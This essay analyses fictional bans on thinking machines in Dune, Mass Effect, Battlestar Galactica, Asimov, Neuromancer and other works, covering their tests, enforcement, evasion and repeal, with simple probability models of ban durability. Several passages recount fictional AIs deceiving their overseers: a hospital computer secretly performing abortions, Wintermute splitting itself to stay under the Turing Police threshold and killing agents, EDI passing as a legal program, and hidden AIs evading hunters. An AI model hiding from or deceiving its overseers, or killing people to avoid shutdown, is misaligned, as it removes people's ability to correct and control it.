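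According to the Neo Encyclopedia Wiki, the heroine is Jehanne Butler, a priestess whose Bene Gesserit training lets her sense the health of her unborn child. When she wakes from the anaesthetic after the birth, the hospital tells her the child was malformed and it had to perform an abortion, but she knows the child was healthy. The hospital's director, the first computer on the planet that can program itself, turns out to have a secret policy of unjustified abortions. Further investigation reveals that such machines have been controlling society. Dune Wiki's *Sarah Butler*, a page about the dead child, adds that Jehanne used her husband's official access to search the records. She then inspired a revolt on her own planet, which grew into the Jihad once the rebels realised that other planets were no better.

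This computer secretly does things that nobody asked for, which makes it more like Omnius than like the tools in Mohiam's speech. But it has no army and hasn't seized anything. People made it director of a hospital and stopped checking its work, so one patient has to dig through files to find out who is in charge, which Omnius's slaves already knew. The "other men with machines" have mostly disappeared from the story, but dependence is still central to it.

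In his foreword, Herbert called himself the first Dune fan and gave the *Encyclopedia* his "delighted approval", though he kept his views on some issues to himself. McNelly later said that he had proposed a joint prequel based on this version, and that Herbert agreed to the general plot before his death ended the project. McNelly had no written notes from Herbert to support this, and he had a stake in the claim because he was trying to get the *Encyclopedia* reprinted around that time. If his recollection is accurate, Herbert was willing to let the Jihad start with a machine's crime. That suggests he was less committed to Mohiam's explanation than some of his readers are, though it doesn't support the explanation involving Omnius.

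The Herbert estate later declared the *Encyclopedia* was not part of the official history, and Brian Herbert and Anderson said they did not use it. Yet both versions begin with a woman named Butler whose child was killed by a machine. The murder of a child gives readers a more immediate reason to hate the machines than a slow loss of judgement does.

The television series *Dune: Prophecy* (2024), set about ten thousand years before Paul's time, shows the killer robots, but the philosophy behind the ban is discussed mostly in interviews. In a GamesRadar+ article on the first two episodes, Gavia Baker-Whitelaw describes the prologue, in which a giant crab-like robot fires a laser cannon at human soldiers while the narrator speaks of the thinking machines "that had enslaved them". The scene follows the prequels in making the machines the enslavers, and leaves out the "other men" who used machines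 to enslave people in the original novel. Baker-Whitelaw compares it to *The Terminator* and points out that the war in the original novel was about people who had turned their thinking over to machines.

In the series, guests at an engagement party generations after the war are horrified to find that the nine-year-old groom, Pruwet Richese, has a robotic toy. A soldier later burns the boy alive with a mysterious power and calls his death justice. Before anyone knows who killed him, the empress wrongly blames the toy and says that thinking machines are "unpredictable". Her fear makes some sense after a war with robots.

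Showrunner Alison Schapker's explanation of the backstory is closer to Leto's. She told *Variety* that humanity had suffered greatly for outsourcing its thinking, and that today she sees "people totally giving over their thinking" and wonders what happens to them without a machine. This worry has little to do with the prologue's robot shooting at soldiers. The prologue may use an armed robot because it takes only a few seconds to show, whereas a machine-attitude would probably take most of a season.

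### What Herbert wrote about real computers

Herbert discussed actual computers in *Without Me You're Nothing* (1980), a guide to home computing that he wrote with Max Barnard. He dismissed the idea that computer intelligence would defeat human intelligence, and thought that people "blathering" about it had created probably the biggest barrier to the useful spread of personal computers. He also called "electronic brains" the most misleading name anyone had come up with for computers.

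In passages that *Dune notes* quotes, the book says that "it is not our tools that are at fault" but how people use them and "the beliefs we invest in them". It also questions people's dependence on "limited and limiting systems" and the power structures that have grown up around them. Mohiam raises a similar concern about the power of those who have machines, and Leto about the beliefs of those who rely on them.

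Herbert nevertheless wanted ordinary people to own computers and learn to use them. This is consistent with the novels only if he wasn't recommending the ban, and there are signs that he wasn't. In the later books, Ixian machines that can steer a starship break the Guild's monopoly on travel. *Dune notes* argues that these machines help humanity scatter across the universe, so that no single disaster can kill everyone. Characters who praise the Jihad, such as Mohiam, also tend to belong to groups that benefit from it.

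Herbert's confidence about computer intelligence is harder to reconcile with Siona's vision, which he published a year later. Perhaps he thought of the seeking machines as weapons, which can kill people without outsmarting them. Or he may have imagined things in a novel that he wouldn't have predicted in a computer manual, since he did say that the defeat of human intelligence would make good science fiction. He was also writing about the home computers of 1980, so his comments don't prove much about what he would have thought of far more capable machines.

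### Two dangers and two bans

A thinking machine that always obeyed its owner would solve the problem described in the prequels, but not the one Mohiam describes. In the prequels, Omnius was dangerous because it had aims of its own and the power to pursue them. A reliably obedient machine would at least be safe from rebellion, and there would be a good case for lifting the ban. In Mohiam's account, the machines had always obeyed their owners, who used them to enslave everyone else. By her reasoning, better obedience would make the machines more useful to a tyrant.

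The two accounts would also justify bans on different things. A law meant to prevent another Omnius could permit calculators, filing systems and most narrow AI, since none of these can plan a takeover. It would have to be strict about more capable machines, because a single careless owner might start a disaster. A law meant to stop Mohiam's enslavers would need to cover some fairly unintelligent machines, because even a system that only recognises faces or sorts letters can help a government control its people. But it could be more relaxed about a powerful machine if many people shared its benefits and control over it.

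The two explanations for the ban differ most over who can be trusted to enforce it. If the danger is the machines' own aims, it might make sense for one strong authority to hunt down thinking machines everywhere, and even to keep a few under guard for study. But if the danger is concentrated human power, such an authority recreates it, especially if it keeps any machines for itself.

The Jihad was at best a partial success by Mohiam's standard. It took the machines away from the enslavers, but ten thousand years later an emperor and a few great families rule everyone else and employ mentats to do the calculating. The ban did much better by the standard of the prequels, because it kept humanity free of machine rule for about fifteen thousand years, until Omnius returned in the sequels.

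## What the bans forbid and what they allow

Anyone who enforces a ban on thinking machines must decide which devices count. The societies in these stories use five main tests, and the easiest to apply tend to have the least to do with what makes a machine dangerous. Erewhon judges a machine by when it was invented, and the empire in *Dune* by its likeness to a human mind. The galactic council in *Mass Effect* uses self-awareness, the colonies in *Battlestar Galactica* consider whether computers share data, and Asimov's Earth considers where people use the machine.

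### Age and likeness

An inspector in Erewhon only has to find out when people first used a certain kind of machine, not how it works, so a good history of technology would settle most cases. Improved machines are harder to judge. A new clock built to a very old pattern is presumably allowed, but it is unclear whether it still would be if the clockmaker added a modern spring. The rule also doesn't depend on how harmful a machine is. A country that adopted Erewhon's 271-year limit in 2026 would keep cannon, which were in use by 1755, and ban bicycles, which came later.

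The commandment in *Dune* concerns likeness to a human mind, but an inspector would have to decide what kind of likeness matters. If he compares what the machine and the mind do, an adding machine is illegal because people add in their heads, and a diary might be illegal because people also remember things in their heads. If he compares how they work, many computers would be legal, since they do sums very differently from a person. The Reverend Mother's preferred word, "counterfeit", suggests that the crime is to make a machine that could pass for a person, which would allow a pocket calculator but might forbid a chatbot.

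The empire in *Dune* mostly judges machines by what they do, since it forbids ordinary computers as well as conscious robots. People still use some sophisticated devices when a human does the thinking. The hunter-seeker, a small flying weapon that nearly kills Paul early in the novel, needs an operator nearby to steer it, and nobody treats it as a breach of the ban. Alia's fencing machine is harder to classify because it seems to fight without an operator, yet people regard it as a vice rather than a crime.

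### Self-awareness in *Mass Effect*

In the *Mass Effect* games, many species share a government called the Citadel Council. According to TV Tropes, the Council forbade the creation of true AI across the galaxy in response to a war between one species, the quarians, and the geth, a race of machines they had built. The geth had become sentient and risen up. Millions of quarians died, and the war ended in 1896 by the human calendar, when the survivors fled into exile. Mass Effect Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* adds that the Citadel species had worried about AI before the geth became sentient, so the war probably confirmed an existing fear.

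The wiki defines an AI as a self-aware computing system that can learn and make its own decisions. The law still allows virtual intelligences, or VIs, which fall short of this definition but can help run a space station. In 1896 three police officers confronted three unarmed robots that housed the last AIs on the Citadel. One of the robots protested that destroying them was unlawful, because nobody had heard their appeal. An officer told it to be quiet and said the Council would never overturn its own edict, and the officers then shot all three robots.

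An appeal like this is awkward for a law that tests for self-awareness, because many people would give a machine rights for the same reason the law condemns it. Advocacy groups in the games argue that an AI is a living, conscious being and deserves the same rights as anyone else, so an inspector's proof that a machine was illegal would also be strong evidence for their case. They even object to the word "artificial" as racist.

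An inspector would struggle to prove that a machine is conscious by talking to it, since a programmer could make a VI claim to be conscious, and an AI could deny it. The games make his job easier by tying AI to hardware. According to Mass Effect Wiki, a conscious AI requires adaptive code, a slow and expensive education, and a special quantum computer called a blue box. It cannot travel over a network. Without the box it is only a set of data files, and loading these into another box creates a different personality. The inspector could therefore search for blue boxes instead of testing for consciousness. But the wiki distinguishes AIs of this type from "shared-intelligence networks like the geth", so he would probably miss the kind of machine that started the war.

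In *Mass Effect 2*, the ban on AI helps one AI pass as a VI. The human supremacist group Cerberus secretly builds an AI called EDI into its new warship, the *Normandy*, with heavy restrictions to keep it under control. According to TV Tropes, people who don't know the secret assume that EDI is an ordinary VI, because nobody sane would let a true AI run a whole ship.

In the tie-in novel *Mass Effect Andromeda: Initiation*, thieves steal the core code of an illegal AI designed by Alec Ryder, and a space station's VI, which is legal, ends up running a simulation of it. The simulation can manage some tasks as an AI would, but it crashes if it has too much to do. The definition doesn't settle whether a better simulation would count as an AI. The series mentions an AI detector based on comparisons with data from an experimental AI, but Mass Effect Wiki calls it only "supposedly working".

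Inspectors would also have to recheck machines over time. The geth were not sentient at first, so a machine that passes when it leaves the factory may fail years later. The law also has exceptions, so an inspector who found a blue box would have to check whose it was. These exceptions are presumably why the wiki describes AI as "technically illegal". By 2183 the Council had licensed four companies to develop AI for research. The Alliance, humanity's government, had no such licence for its work at a facility called Sidon, and faced heavy fines when the research came to light in 2165.

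### Networks in *Battlestar Galactica*

The Cylons in *Battlestar Galactica* began as simple robots. According to *Battlestar Galactica Series Bible* (Moore, 2003), a guide for the writers of the new series, people first used them for dangerous work such as mining and then as soldiers. The Cylons became self-aware and rebelled, and during the ten-year war that followed they learned to infiltrate their enemies' computers. The twelve human colonies responded by getting rid of networking, which Moore defines as "the ability of computers to share data and talk to each other", and so lost the internet, wireless communications and satellite imagery. When the Cylons also found ways to interfere with microprocessors, the colonies started giving up microwave ovens, mobile phones and handheld games.

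For the war, the colonies built twelve large warships called battlestars, one each. The computers on board worked separately and were no more advanced than an Apple II, a home computer from 1977. Officers had to read long checklists while sailors flipped switches, and pilots flew the fighters without automated systems.

An inspector could apply the network rule without knowing anything about minds, by looking for cables and transmitters and checking whether data passed between two machines. But the rule is vaguer than it seems. Data can also travel on a disk, or through an officer who reads a number off one screen and types it into another computer. The crew of a battlestar presumably does this constantly, so the rule permits a network as long as people form part of it. A modern computer also contains many parts that exchange data, and Moore's definition doesn't specify how much a part must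 do before it counts as a computer.

The war ended in an armistice, and for forty years nobody saw a Cylon. AI research remained illegal despite protests from technologists, according to Battlestar Wiki's *Artificial intelligence*, but the network ban lapsed. Battlestar Wiki's *Miniseries, Analysis* explains that the colonies brought back integrated systems as they grew more confident of their security. Their main reason for confidence was the long peace, which was weak evidence because they didn't know what the Cylons were doing.

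By the time the series starts, the fleet has about 120 battlestars, and nearly all are more advanced than the *Galactica*, one of the original twelve. The defence ministry has kept the ship in service mainly for publicity and is about to turn it into a museum. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Miniseries, Night 1*, Laura Roslin, the education secretary, asks to install a computer network for students, but William Adama, the ship's commander, refuses because he still allows no networked computers on board.

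The Cylons attack soon afterwards. Gaius Baltar is the scientist behind the fleet's new navigation program, and his lover, a Cylon who looks like a human woman, has used him to put a backdoor into it. When a squadron of modern fighters flies out to meet two Cylon craft, the Cylons switch off every fighter through the backdoor and destroy them all. The *Galactica*'s pilots have to use old fighters from the museum, which the Cylons cannot switch off. The ship had also received the sabotaged program, but the crew had never loaded it. Battlestar Wiki's *Colonial Computer History* points out that the program needs a network.

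The story is a good argument for the old rule, although the *Galactica* was also lucky. It had no ammunition when the attack began, and a nuclear missile hit it. Eighty-five of the crew died when an officer opened burning compartments to space to put out the fire. The ship survived because it could still jump to an arms depot. The colonies' ban on AI research was still in force, but it didn't protect them because the dangerous AI already existed elsewhere.

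A few weeks later the crew break the network rule. They have lost the civilian ships they were protecting, and a Cylon warship is close enough to destroy them. Working out where the civilians went would take ten minutes with four computers linked, but twelve hours with separate computers, and the crew probably wouldn't survive that long. Felix Gaeta, one of the officers, links the computers and sets up a series of firewalls, and a Cylon virus gets through the last one just as he disconnects the network. The crew believe they have removed the virus, but it returns weeks later, able to take over the whole ship. It nearly kills them, and they have to erase every hard drive.

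### Place of use on Asimov's Earth

On Asimov's Earth, robots are legal only for research, but people can use them freely on other worlds. The ban nearly ruins U.S. Robots, the leading manufacturer, until it develops a market in space. Its first attempt, a mining station on Mercury, fails, but a later attempt becomes a business worth billions. Manufacturers had tried to prevent the ban by making their robots obviously safe. In the story "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury find some of these old models, which call people "Master" and refuse to go out without a human rider on their shoulders. These safety features did not save the market on Earth, perhaps because people disliked having robots around more than they feared any particular accident.

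An inspector can easily check which planet a machine is on and can probably find out whether its owner is doing research, but may find it much harder to tell whether the machine is a robot. In "Evidence", another story in *I, Robot*, a political opponent accuses Stephen Byerley, a lawyer running for office, of being a robot that looks human. Byerley eats an apple in front of Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist. She says this proves nothing, because anyone who could build such a good imitation would have made it able to eat.

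An official then arrives with a court order to search Byerley's house for illegal robots. Byerley replies that the order covers the house and grounds but not the inside of his body. It also names him as the owner of the house, and a robot cannot own property, so the order implies that he is human. The official secretly takes an X-ray photograph, but Byerley is wearing a shield that spoils it. Calvin's only other method is to study his behaviour. Every robot must avoid harming people, obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority, so Byerley would prove himself human by breaking one of these laws. If he keeps them all, he could be a robot or, as Calvin puts it, "simply be a very good man".

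The ban also doesn't cover machines without bodies. In the last story of *I, Robot*, enormous computers called the Machines run the world's economy from Earth. The law bans a robot nursemaid but allows the Machines, so it reflects people's dislike of seeing robots more than the danger that machines could control them.

### Four real devices under the five rules

The table shows the differences using four real examples: a pocket calculator, a chess program, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and a 2026 AI agent that can finish a day's programming alone. The chess and protein programs are clearly narrow AI, and the calculator is simpler still. The agent is much closer to general AI, because it has to plan, test its work and correct its own mistakes, and the model behind it can usually do many other jobs.

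Each verdict is for a country on Earth that adopts the rule in 2026. For *Battlestar Galactica*, the verdicts cover only the network ban, not the separate ban on AI research.

| Device | *Erewhon*: age | *Dune*: likeness to a mind | *Mass Effect*: self-awareness | *Battlestar Galactica*: networks | Asimov's Earth: place of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Illegal | Illegal | Legal | Legal | Legal |
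| Chess program | Illegal | Illegal | Legal | Legal offline | Legal |
| Protein-structure predictor | Illegal | Illegal in practice, though the wording is doubtful | Legal | Legal on one computer, but hard to develop | Legal |
| 2026 AI agent | Illegal | Illegal | Unclear | Illegal | Legal unless it controls a robot |

Erewhon's rule would forbid the calculator. Mechanical ones existed in the 1640s, but the electronics are recent, and the Erewhonians wanted to destroy improvements as well as new machines. The empire in *Dune* would forbid the protein program for being a computer, even though it has the best defence under the commandment. Nobody can work out a protein's shape in their head, so the program doesn't closely resemble a human mind.

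The verdict on the agent is least certain under the *Mass Effect* rule. Chess and protein programs may have learned from millions of examples, but they usually stop learning once released, and they make no decisions outside their one task. The agent chooses its own methods, decides when it has finished and can adapt to what it finds. If the law defines an AI as a program that is self-aware as well as able to learn and make independent decisions, the developer could call the agent a VI. An inspector could not prove otherwise, because nobody knows how to show whether the agent is self-aware. The agent also has no blue box for the inspector to find, because it is software that people can copy from one set of chips to another.

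The network rule forbids the agent regardless of its intelligence, because such an agent normally runs on many linked processors in a data centre and its users reach it over the internet. The protein program can run on a single good computer, but developers train programs like it on many processors working together. A network ban would therefore restrict the largest AI systems most, at least while they need so much hardware. The rule would allow the agent if it could run on one isolated computer. The stricter version, which the colonies adopted when microprocessors became vulnerable, might forbid the calculator too.

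### Keeping only narrow AI

Of the five, only the *Mass Effect* rule comes close to separating narrow AI from general AI, and even it tests for self-awareness instead of generality. A machine that did nearly everything a person can without being aware of anything might arguably be legal. Erewhon and *Dune* ban both kinds. The other two rules don't depend on how general the AI is. A network ban would forbid two calculators joined by a cable, and Asimov's Earth would forbid a robot that could only sweep floors.

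Very few fictional societies give up only general AI, keep narrow AI and stay rich. Citadel space in *Mass Effect* comes closest. It is prosperous and uses virtual intelligences (VIs) where other settings would have AIs. According to Battlestar Wiki, the colonies in the original *Battlestar Galactica* (1978) have a similar law, which bans fully sentient AI but allows drones with limited and controlled cognition, such as the robot pet Muffit. But the colonies have been fighting the Cylons for a thousand years and soon become a fleet of refugees, so viewers see little of what such drones could do for a society at peace.

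TV Tropes lists some other near cases. In the *X* series of space games, Earth forbids research into artificial general intelligence after drones built to make planets habitable turn on it. This law bans the right category, although the disaster came from a faulty software update to specialised machines. The Jovian Republic in the role-playing game *Eclipse Phase* also bans all general AI, but it belongs to a civilisation that has lost Earth and most of its population in a war with machines, so it is not an example of a comfortable society. In the Japanese series *Macross*, the ban covers all AI research and development. The military keeps its drone fighters under human control and limits how well they can fly, so people there give up some of the benefits of narrow AI too.

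In *Star Trek: Picard*, the Federation bans synthetic life-forms, yet one starship has five holograms, for medicine, navigation, hospitality, tactics and engineering. Despite their specialized jobs, they don't seem to be narrow AI, because according to TV Tropes, Starfleet's holograms are sapient. The ban therefore seems to cover only artificial people with solid bodies.

Writers have good reason to avoid a ban on general AI alone. If a society keeps excellent narrow AI, nobody has to become a mentat or fly a warship by hand, so the ban makes little difference to the plot. Such a ban would also be hard to show on screen, since a ship flown by narrow AI looks much the same as one flown by general AI.

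In Asimov's "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), narrow machines become acceptable on Earth, but as part of a scheme to undo the ban. U.S. Robots asks two advanced robots, George Nine and George Ten, how to get the public used to robots. They recommend robot animals that each do a single task, such as birds and insects that help manage the environment. People are supposed to get comfortable with these and then accept more capable models. The company puts the two Georges into storage, where they conclude that they are better human beings than the people who built them.

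## How the bans are enforced, evaded and repealed

U.S. Robots hoped to persuade the public to lift its ban. Most violators in these stories would rather hide a machine than challenge the ban, so the authorities have to find the machine before they can punish anyone. The authorities are also tempted to build a machine themselves, and often do.

### Finding the machines

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, the Turing Police enforce limits on AI. LitCharts' *Turing Police* describes them as an international agency that stops AIs from becoming too powerful or self-aware, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Most of the AIs they police are no great threat. According to the William Gibson Wiki, some are about as intelligent as dogs and sell as expensive pets. The smarter ones are rare and mostly work for armies and corporations. Wintermute, the AI behind the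 novel's plot, even has Swiss citizenship, although the rich Tessier-Ashpool family owns its software and the computer it runs on.

The police rely on restraints built into each machine. The Dixie Flatline, a recording of a dead hacker's mind, tells Case, a hacker recruited by Wintermute, that every AI has "an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead". He says an AI may work hard and amuse itself in its spare time, but the police will wipe it the moment it starts working out how to make itself smarter. *Ahead of curve* (2023), a blog post about the novel, quotes the passage.

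Someone still has to notice when to fire, and the Flatline admits that he can't see how anyone would distinguish a move by the parent company from a move the AI makes on its own. A large corporation hires people, buys software and shifts money every day, so Wintermute can do the same without looking any different from its owners. The family also built its AIs to fit the law. A review on MostlyFiction says that Wintermute and its sibling, Neuromancer, are two parts of a superintelligent entity, with barriers between them so that the Turing police won't destroy them. Any law with a threshold can be evaded this way, because each half can stay under the limit until someone joins them.

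Before Case can help remove the barriers, a clinic in the Japanese city of Chiba has to repair his damaged nerves. Brians (2016), in the university study guide *William Gibson*, notes that Wintermute evidently designed the operation, and that it was so advanced that the clinic grew rich from the knowledge, which led to Case's arrest. Looking for discoveries that nobody should have been able to make is a sensible way to detect a hidden AI, but it works only after the AI has accomplished something. By then, Case is already in the space resort where the family lives.

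Three Turing agents arrest Case, tell him what his job really is and ask whether he cares nothing for his own species. Wintermute kills all three, using a small aircraft and a gardening robot. Case goes back to work, partly because his employers have put sacs of poison in his blood vessels that will undo the operation if he quits. The two AIs merge, and the merged AI spreads through the world's computer network, so a weapon wired to one machine can presumably no longer stop it.

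The agents arrested the hacker before they wiped the machine, probably because they didn't yet have enough evidence against it. Police who wiped AIs on suspicion would destroy many innocent and very valuable ones, and the armies and corporations that own them would soon stop them. Still, the delay looks foolish in hindsight. When a suspect can think faster than the police, waiting for proof is much less reasonable than it would be with a smuggler.

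The Mercatoria, the empire in Iain M. Banks's novel *The Algebraist*, hunts thinking machines without waiting for proof that any are present. SelfAwarePatterns' review, *The Algebraist* (2025), puts the empire's war with the machines about seven thousand years before the story, and the empire is still hunting the survivors. The novel's first chapter begins with one of them hiding among the frozen debris at the edge of a solar system. It watches at least three ships sweep the debris with lasers, section by section, with what it calls "plodding, bureaucratic systematicism". It had expected to be safe there, but it realises that many others have made the same assumption and that the hunters will continue until they find it or satisfy themselves that nothing is there.

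Another AI, the prologue's narrator, survives in much less obscure surroundings as the head gardener of a distinguished family. Fassin Taak, the novel's hero, has known it all his life and chats with it while it trims bushes, but he discovers only at the end that it is an AI. The search of the debris was thorough, but an inspector would have no reason to suspect a gardener that has behaved well for decades. EDI, the warship's AI in *Mass Effect 2*, similarly escapes notice by passing for a legal program.

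Distance protects some fugitives too. Ships in the novel can travel faster than light only through wormholes, and someone destroyed the one at Taak's home system, Ulubis, more than 250 years before the story. The nearest working wormhole is 214 years' travel away, so an agency that depends on sending ships from elsewhere can do little to enforce the ban there.

### Punishing machines and people

Most of these societies destroy an illegal machine on sight, so it has no reason to surrender. The fugitive in the ice knows that the hunters have taken others of its kind apart before killing them. It fears death and thinks about revenge, and it admits that they hunt it because it might take revenge. The police will destroy Wintermute's mind if they find out what it is planning, so killing three agents hardly worsens its position. An offer of exile or safe storage might bring a few AIs out of hiding,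 but the authorities would then have to guard machines they fear and trust them to stay put.

The penalties for people vary much more. In *Dune: Prophecy*, owning a machine like the nine-year-old groom's robotic lizard is a capital crime, according to Space.com's *What was the War of the Thinking Machines in 'Dune: Prophecy'?*. In *Mass Effect*, Alec Ryder builds an illegal AI to try to save his wife's life. TV Tropes reports that when the authorities find out, he and his children end up on a galaxy-wide blacklist. He then joins an expedition to another galaxy, which lets him continue the work because of the exceptional circumstances. The Terran Confederacy bombards suspected AI sites from orbit and sometimes destroys the rest of the planet to be sure.

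People who expect their planet to be bombarded for building an AI have a strong reason to stop their engineers from building one. But if they discover that the engineers have already built one, they have an equally strong reason to say nothing. Milder penalties make it easier for neighbours and colleagues to report a violation, but they also deter violations less.

The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose that a secret machine is worth G to its owner if it stays hidden, and that the authorities find it with probability q, in which case the owner loses L. The owner gains on average if (1 − q)G is greater than qL. If the authorities catch half of all cheats, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter them. If they catch one in ten, the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain. Some prizes are too large for this to work, such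 as an empire, because nobody could pay a fine of nine times its value, and even the threat of death may not deter someone who expects to rule it.

### When the enforcers cheat

The Mercatoria tells its subjects that AIs are too dangerous to exist, but it makes a few heavily restrained ones in emergencies, which suggests that it considers some of them manageable. This seems more hypocritical than letting only the police carry guns, because the empire doesn't admit to having a licensing system. The exemption also preserves the skill of building AIs, so if the empire fell, its engineers would be the people best able to break the ban.

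One surviving AI claims that the Mercatoria started the machine war itself by staging attacks and blaming them on machines. TV Tropes points out that nobody in the novel corroborates this, and the AI has an obvious interest in blaming the Mercatoria. The claim is also hard to check because the Mercatoria controls most of the places where evidence might be.

In *Star Trek: Picard*, synthetic workers on Mars suddenly turn on the people there in 2385 and destroy the shipyards, including a fleet the Federation is building to rescue the Romulans, a rival people whose sun is about to explode. The Federation bans synthetic life-forms and abandons the rescue. The Zhat Vash, a secret Romulan order, arranged the attack. They have found a vanished civilisation's warning that advanced synthetic life leads to catastrophe, and they are frightened enough to sacrifice huge numbers of their own people to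 prevent it. Their agent Oh infiltrates Starfleet, the Federation's fleet, to set up the attack, and by 2399 she is its head of security.

Enforcement in Jean-Luc Picard's world is deeply corrupt. Picard, a retired admiral, tells Starfleet that Romulan assassins have killed a young woman who turns out to be an android. An admiral passes the matter to Oh, who should investigate the killing but is already working with the assassins. Starfleet had earlier ordered a captain to kill two visitors who turned out to be synthetic, and the captain killed himself afterwards. Oh also shows a scientist, Agnes Jurati, a telepathic vision of what synthetic life might do. Jurati then murders her former lover Bruce Maddox, who has been building androids illegally.

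Maddox had sent two of those androids to find out why the ban existed. The people who expose the fraud are therefore breaking the law, and the truth might never have come out if Starfleet had enforced the ban perfectly. The ban has victims besides the androids. Picard's old friends William Riker and Deanna Troi lost their son to an illness because the ban covered the treatment he needed.

When Starfleet learns that the revolt was staged, the Federation repeals the ban. This is fair to the synthetic workers on Mars, but the staging is weak evidence that synthetics are safe. The attack showed that an enemy could turn thousands of them into weapons, which is a serious danger even if they never wanted to rebel. Just before the repeal, the androids on Maddox's hidden planet also start to summon powerful synthetic beings who are willing to wipe out organic life, until Picard persuades one of the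 androids, Soji, to stop. The Zhat Vash were murderers, but they were right that such beings existed. A careful government would probably have replaced the ban with a narrower restriction, and the Federation seems to have one much later. According to TV Tropes, fully integrated AIs still may not control starships in the 32nd century of *Star Trek: Discovery*.

Most repeals have less dramatic causes. In the *Blade Runner* films, artificial humans called replicants are illegal on Earth, and special police kill any who come there. Between the first film and its sequel, the law changes because newer models have proved more reliable. This is a better reason than the Federation's because it concerns how the machines behave now. But a manufacturer would say its new models were reliable whether or not they were, and a ban meant to be permanent is supposed to survive such assurances.

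Enforcement can fail even where priests are in charge. In the later part of Dan Simmons's *Hyperion Cantos*, the Church forbids AIs while its leaders secretly serve them. An inspector who answers to nobody weakens any ban, and the verification sections of draft treaties on real AI have to address the same problem. These novels and series seldom show an independent body with the right to inspect the rulers' own laboratories. The Mercatoria presumably lacks one because such a body might have found its AIs quickly.

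### The planet that sold to everyone

According to a passage from *Dune Messiah* in *Dune notes*, the Butlerian Jihad wiped out thinking machines in "most of the universe". Dune Wiki says the planets Ix and Richese escaped its more severe effects and became the leading makers of machines. *The Dune Encyclopedia*, in an explanation that Dune Wiki also summarises, says Ix lay at the edge of human settlement and was cut off for several centuries by the destruction around it. Its people were well fed and had time to experiment, and they took care to avoid machines that could control a population. This explanation isn't in Herbert's novels, but it is plausible, because a revolt that depends on crowds will be weakest in places that crowds can't easily reach.

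By *God Emperor of Dune*, the Ixians are secretly building computers again. They also sell many devices that are merely suspicious. Leto, who explains why people destroyed the machines, is one of their customers. He travels in a cart built on Ix and records his journals with an Ixian device that takes down his thoughts. Neither clearly breaks the commandment, but his purchases help keep its most likely violators in business.

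The empire could have closed Ix down, because for most of this history nobody could travel between the stars without the Spacing Guild. Leto's father, Paul, once had the Guild stop all trade with the planet. According to Dune Wiki, the dispute was over taxes and a constitution, and Ix gave in. Nobody seems to have used an embargo to enforce the ban, presumably because everyone powerful enough to order one was buying from Ix.

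The Ixians later invent the no-field, which hides whatever is inside it even from Leto, who can see the future. In a chamber hidden this way, they raise Hwi Noree, a woman bred to attract him and disrupt his plans. Meanwhile they work with the Guild on a machine to replace its navigators. The Guild takes part even though it owes its monopoly to the ban on computers, because its navigators depend on melange and Leto controls the supply. The machine is ready a few decades after his death, and the monopoly ends.

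The Guild and Ix could expect so much from this machine because nobody else had anything like it. A navigation program that would be worth very little in a civilisation full of computers is worth almost any risk in Leto's empire. A house that secretly owns a computer has the same kind of advantage over rivals who rely on mentats, as does a general whose opponents fly their warships by hand. The advantage of being the only one to break a ban tends to grow as the ban becomes more effective. Butler's Erewhonian author saw that competition pushes people to keep improving their machines, and this competition continues under a ban.

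Being the only one to break a ban is not always an advantage. A telephone is useless to someone who owns the only one, and some kinds of computing also become more valuable as more people share them. Cheating is also harder when others obey the ban, because a cheat can no longer buy parts or hire experienced engineers. In Dune, Ix matters so much because it keeps the parts and the engineers in one place. Cheating is probably hardest to start soon after a ban begins, when the factories have closed. A cheat who has overcome these obstacles once can continue fairly easily.

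Giving up AI is also dangerous when an enemy hasn't done the same. In Robert Evans's novel *After the Revolution*, a religious state called the Heavenly Kingdom refuses to use AI even in war. According to TV Tropes, its enemies can therefore jam its drones and make them fall out of the sky, until it learns to guide them with processors made from living tissue. The Mercatoria faces a similar problem with the Dwellers, an ancient species who live in gas giants and never accepted its laws. They give refuge to AIs, and when a warlord threatens them, they destroy much of his fleet. The empire can forbid its own subjects to help an AI, but it can't safely search a Dweller planet.

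### How long a ban could last

Even a small yearly risk of failure is a serious problem for a ban meant to last forever. Let p be the chance that someone violates the ban successfully in a given year. Success means building a forbidden machine that nobody manages to destroy or contain. If p is the same every year and the years are independent, the ban survives N years with probability (1 − p)^N, which approaches zero as N grows, even if p is small.

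| Chance of a successful violation each year | Ban survives 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.007% | 99% | 93% | 50% |

For a ban to have an even chance of lasting the ten thousand years from the Jihad to *Dune*, its risk of failing must be about 0.007% a year, or one in roughly 14,400. This comes from solving (1 − p)^10,000 = 1/2, where p is the yearly risk. With a risk of 1% a year, a ban would have an even chance of failing within 69 years.

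A ban is harder to maintain across a large civilisation. Suppose that a thousand worlds enforce it independently, each with a 0.007% risk of failure per year, and that a single failure anywhere is enough to end it. Each world has an even chance of keeping the ban for ten thousand years. But the chance that at least one world fails in a given year is almost 7%, so the ban as a whole has an even chance of collapsing within ten years. For the whole ban to have an even chance of lasting ten thousand years, each world would have to cut its yearly risk to about one in 14 million.

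A failure on one world need not end the ban. Ix built computers in secret, and the rest of the empire went on much as before. The ban can survive if the other worlds stop a violation from spreading. If each of the thousand worlds produced an illegal machine once every thousand years, the civilisation would face about one a year. For it to have an even chance of lasting ten thousand years, its enforcers could fail to contain at most one machine in 14,400. They might manage that with forbidden calculators, but it is much less believable with superintelligence, since the first one to escape might be able to defeat the enforcers, as the merged AI in *Neuromancer* apparently could.

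The assumption that p stays constant is the least realistic part of the calculation. The risk could fall over time as engineers die and their books disappear. It could also fall if people stop wanting to use the machines, as in Erewhon, or come to find them disgusting. Groups that profit from the ban, such as the Guild before its quarrel with Leto, also have a reason to defend it.

Uncertainty about p also raises the chance that a ban lasts. Suppose half of all bans are weak, with a 1% risk of failing each year, and half are strong, with a 0.01% risk. About 18% of all bans would last ten thousand years, because more than a third of the strong ones would survive. A ban with the average risk, about 0.5% every year, would have essentially no chance of lasting that long. Nearly all the weak bans would fail in the first few centuries, so a ban that is already five hundred years old is almost certainly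 strong, and its chance of lasting is much higher than it seemed at the start.

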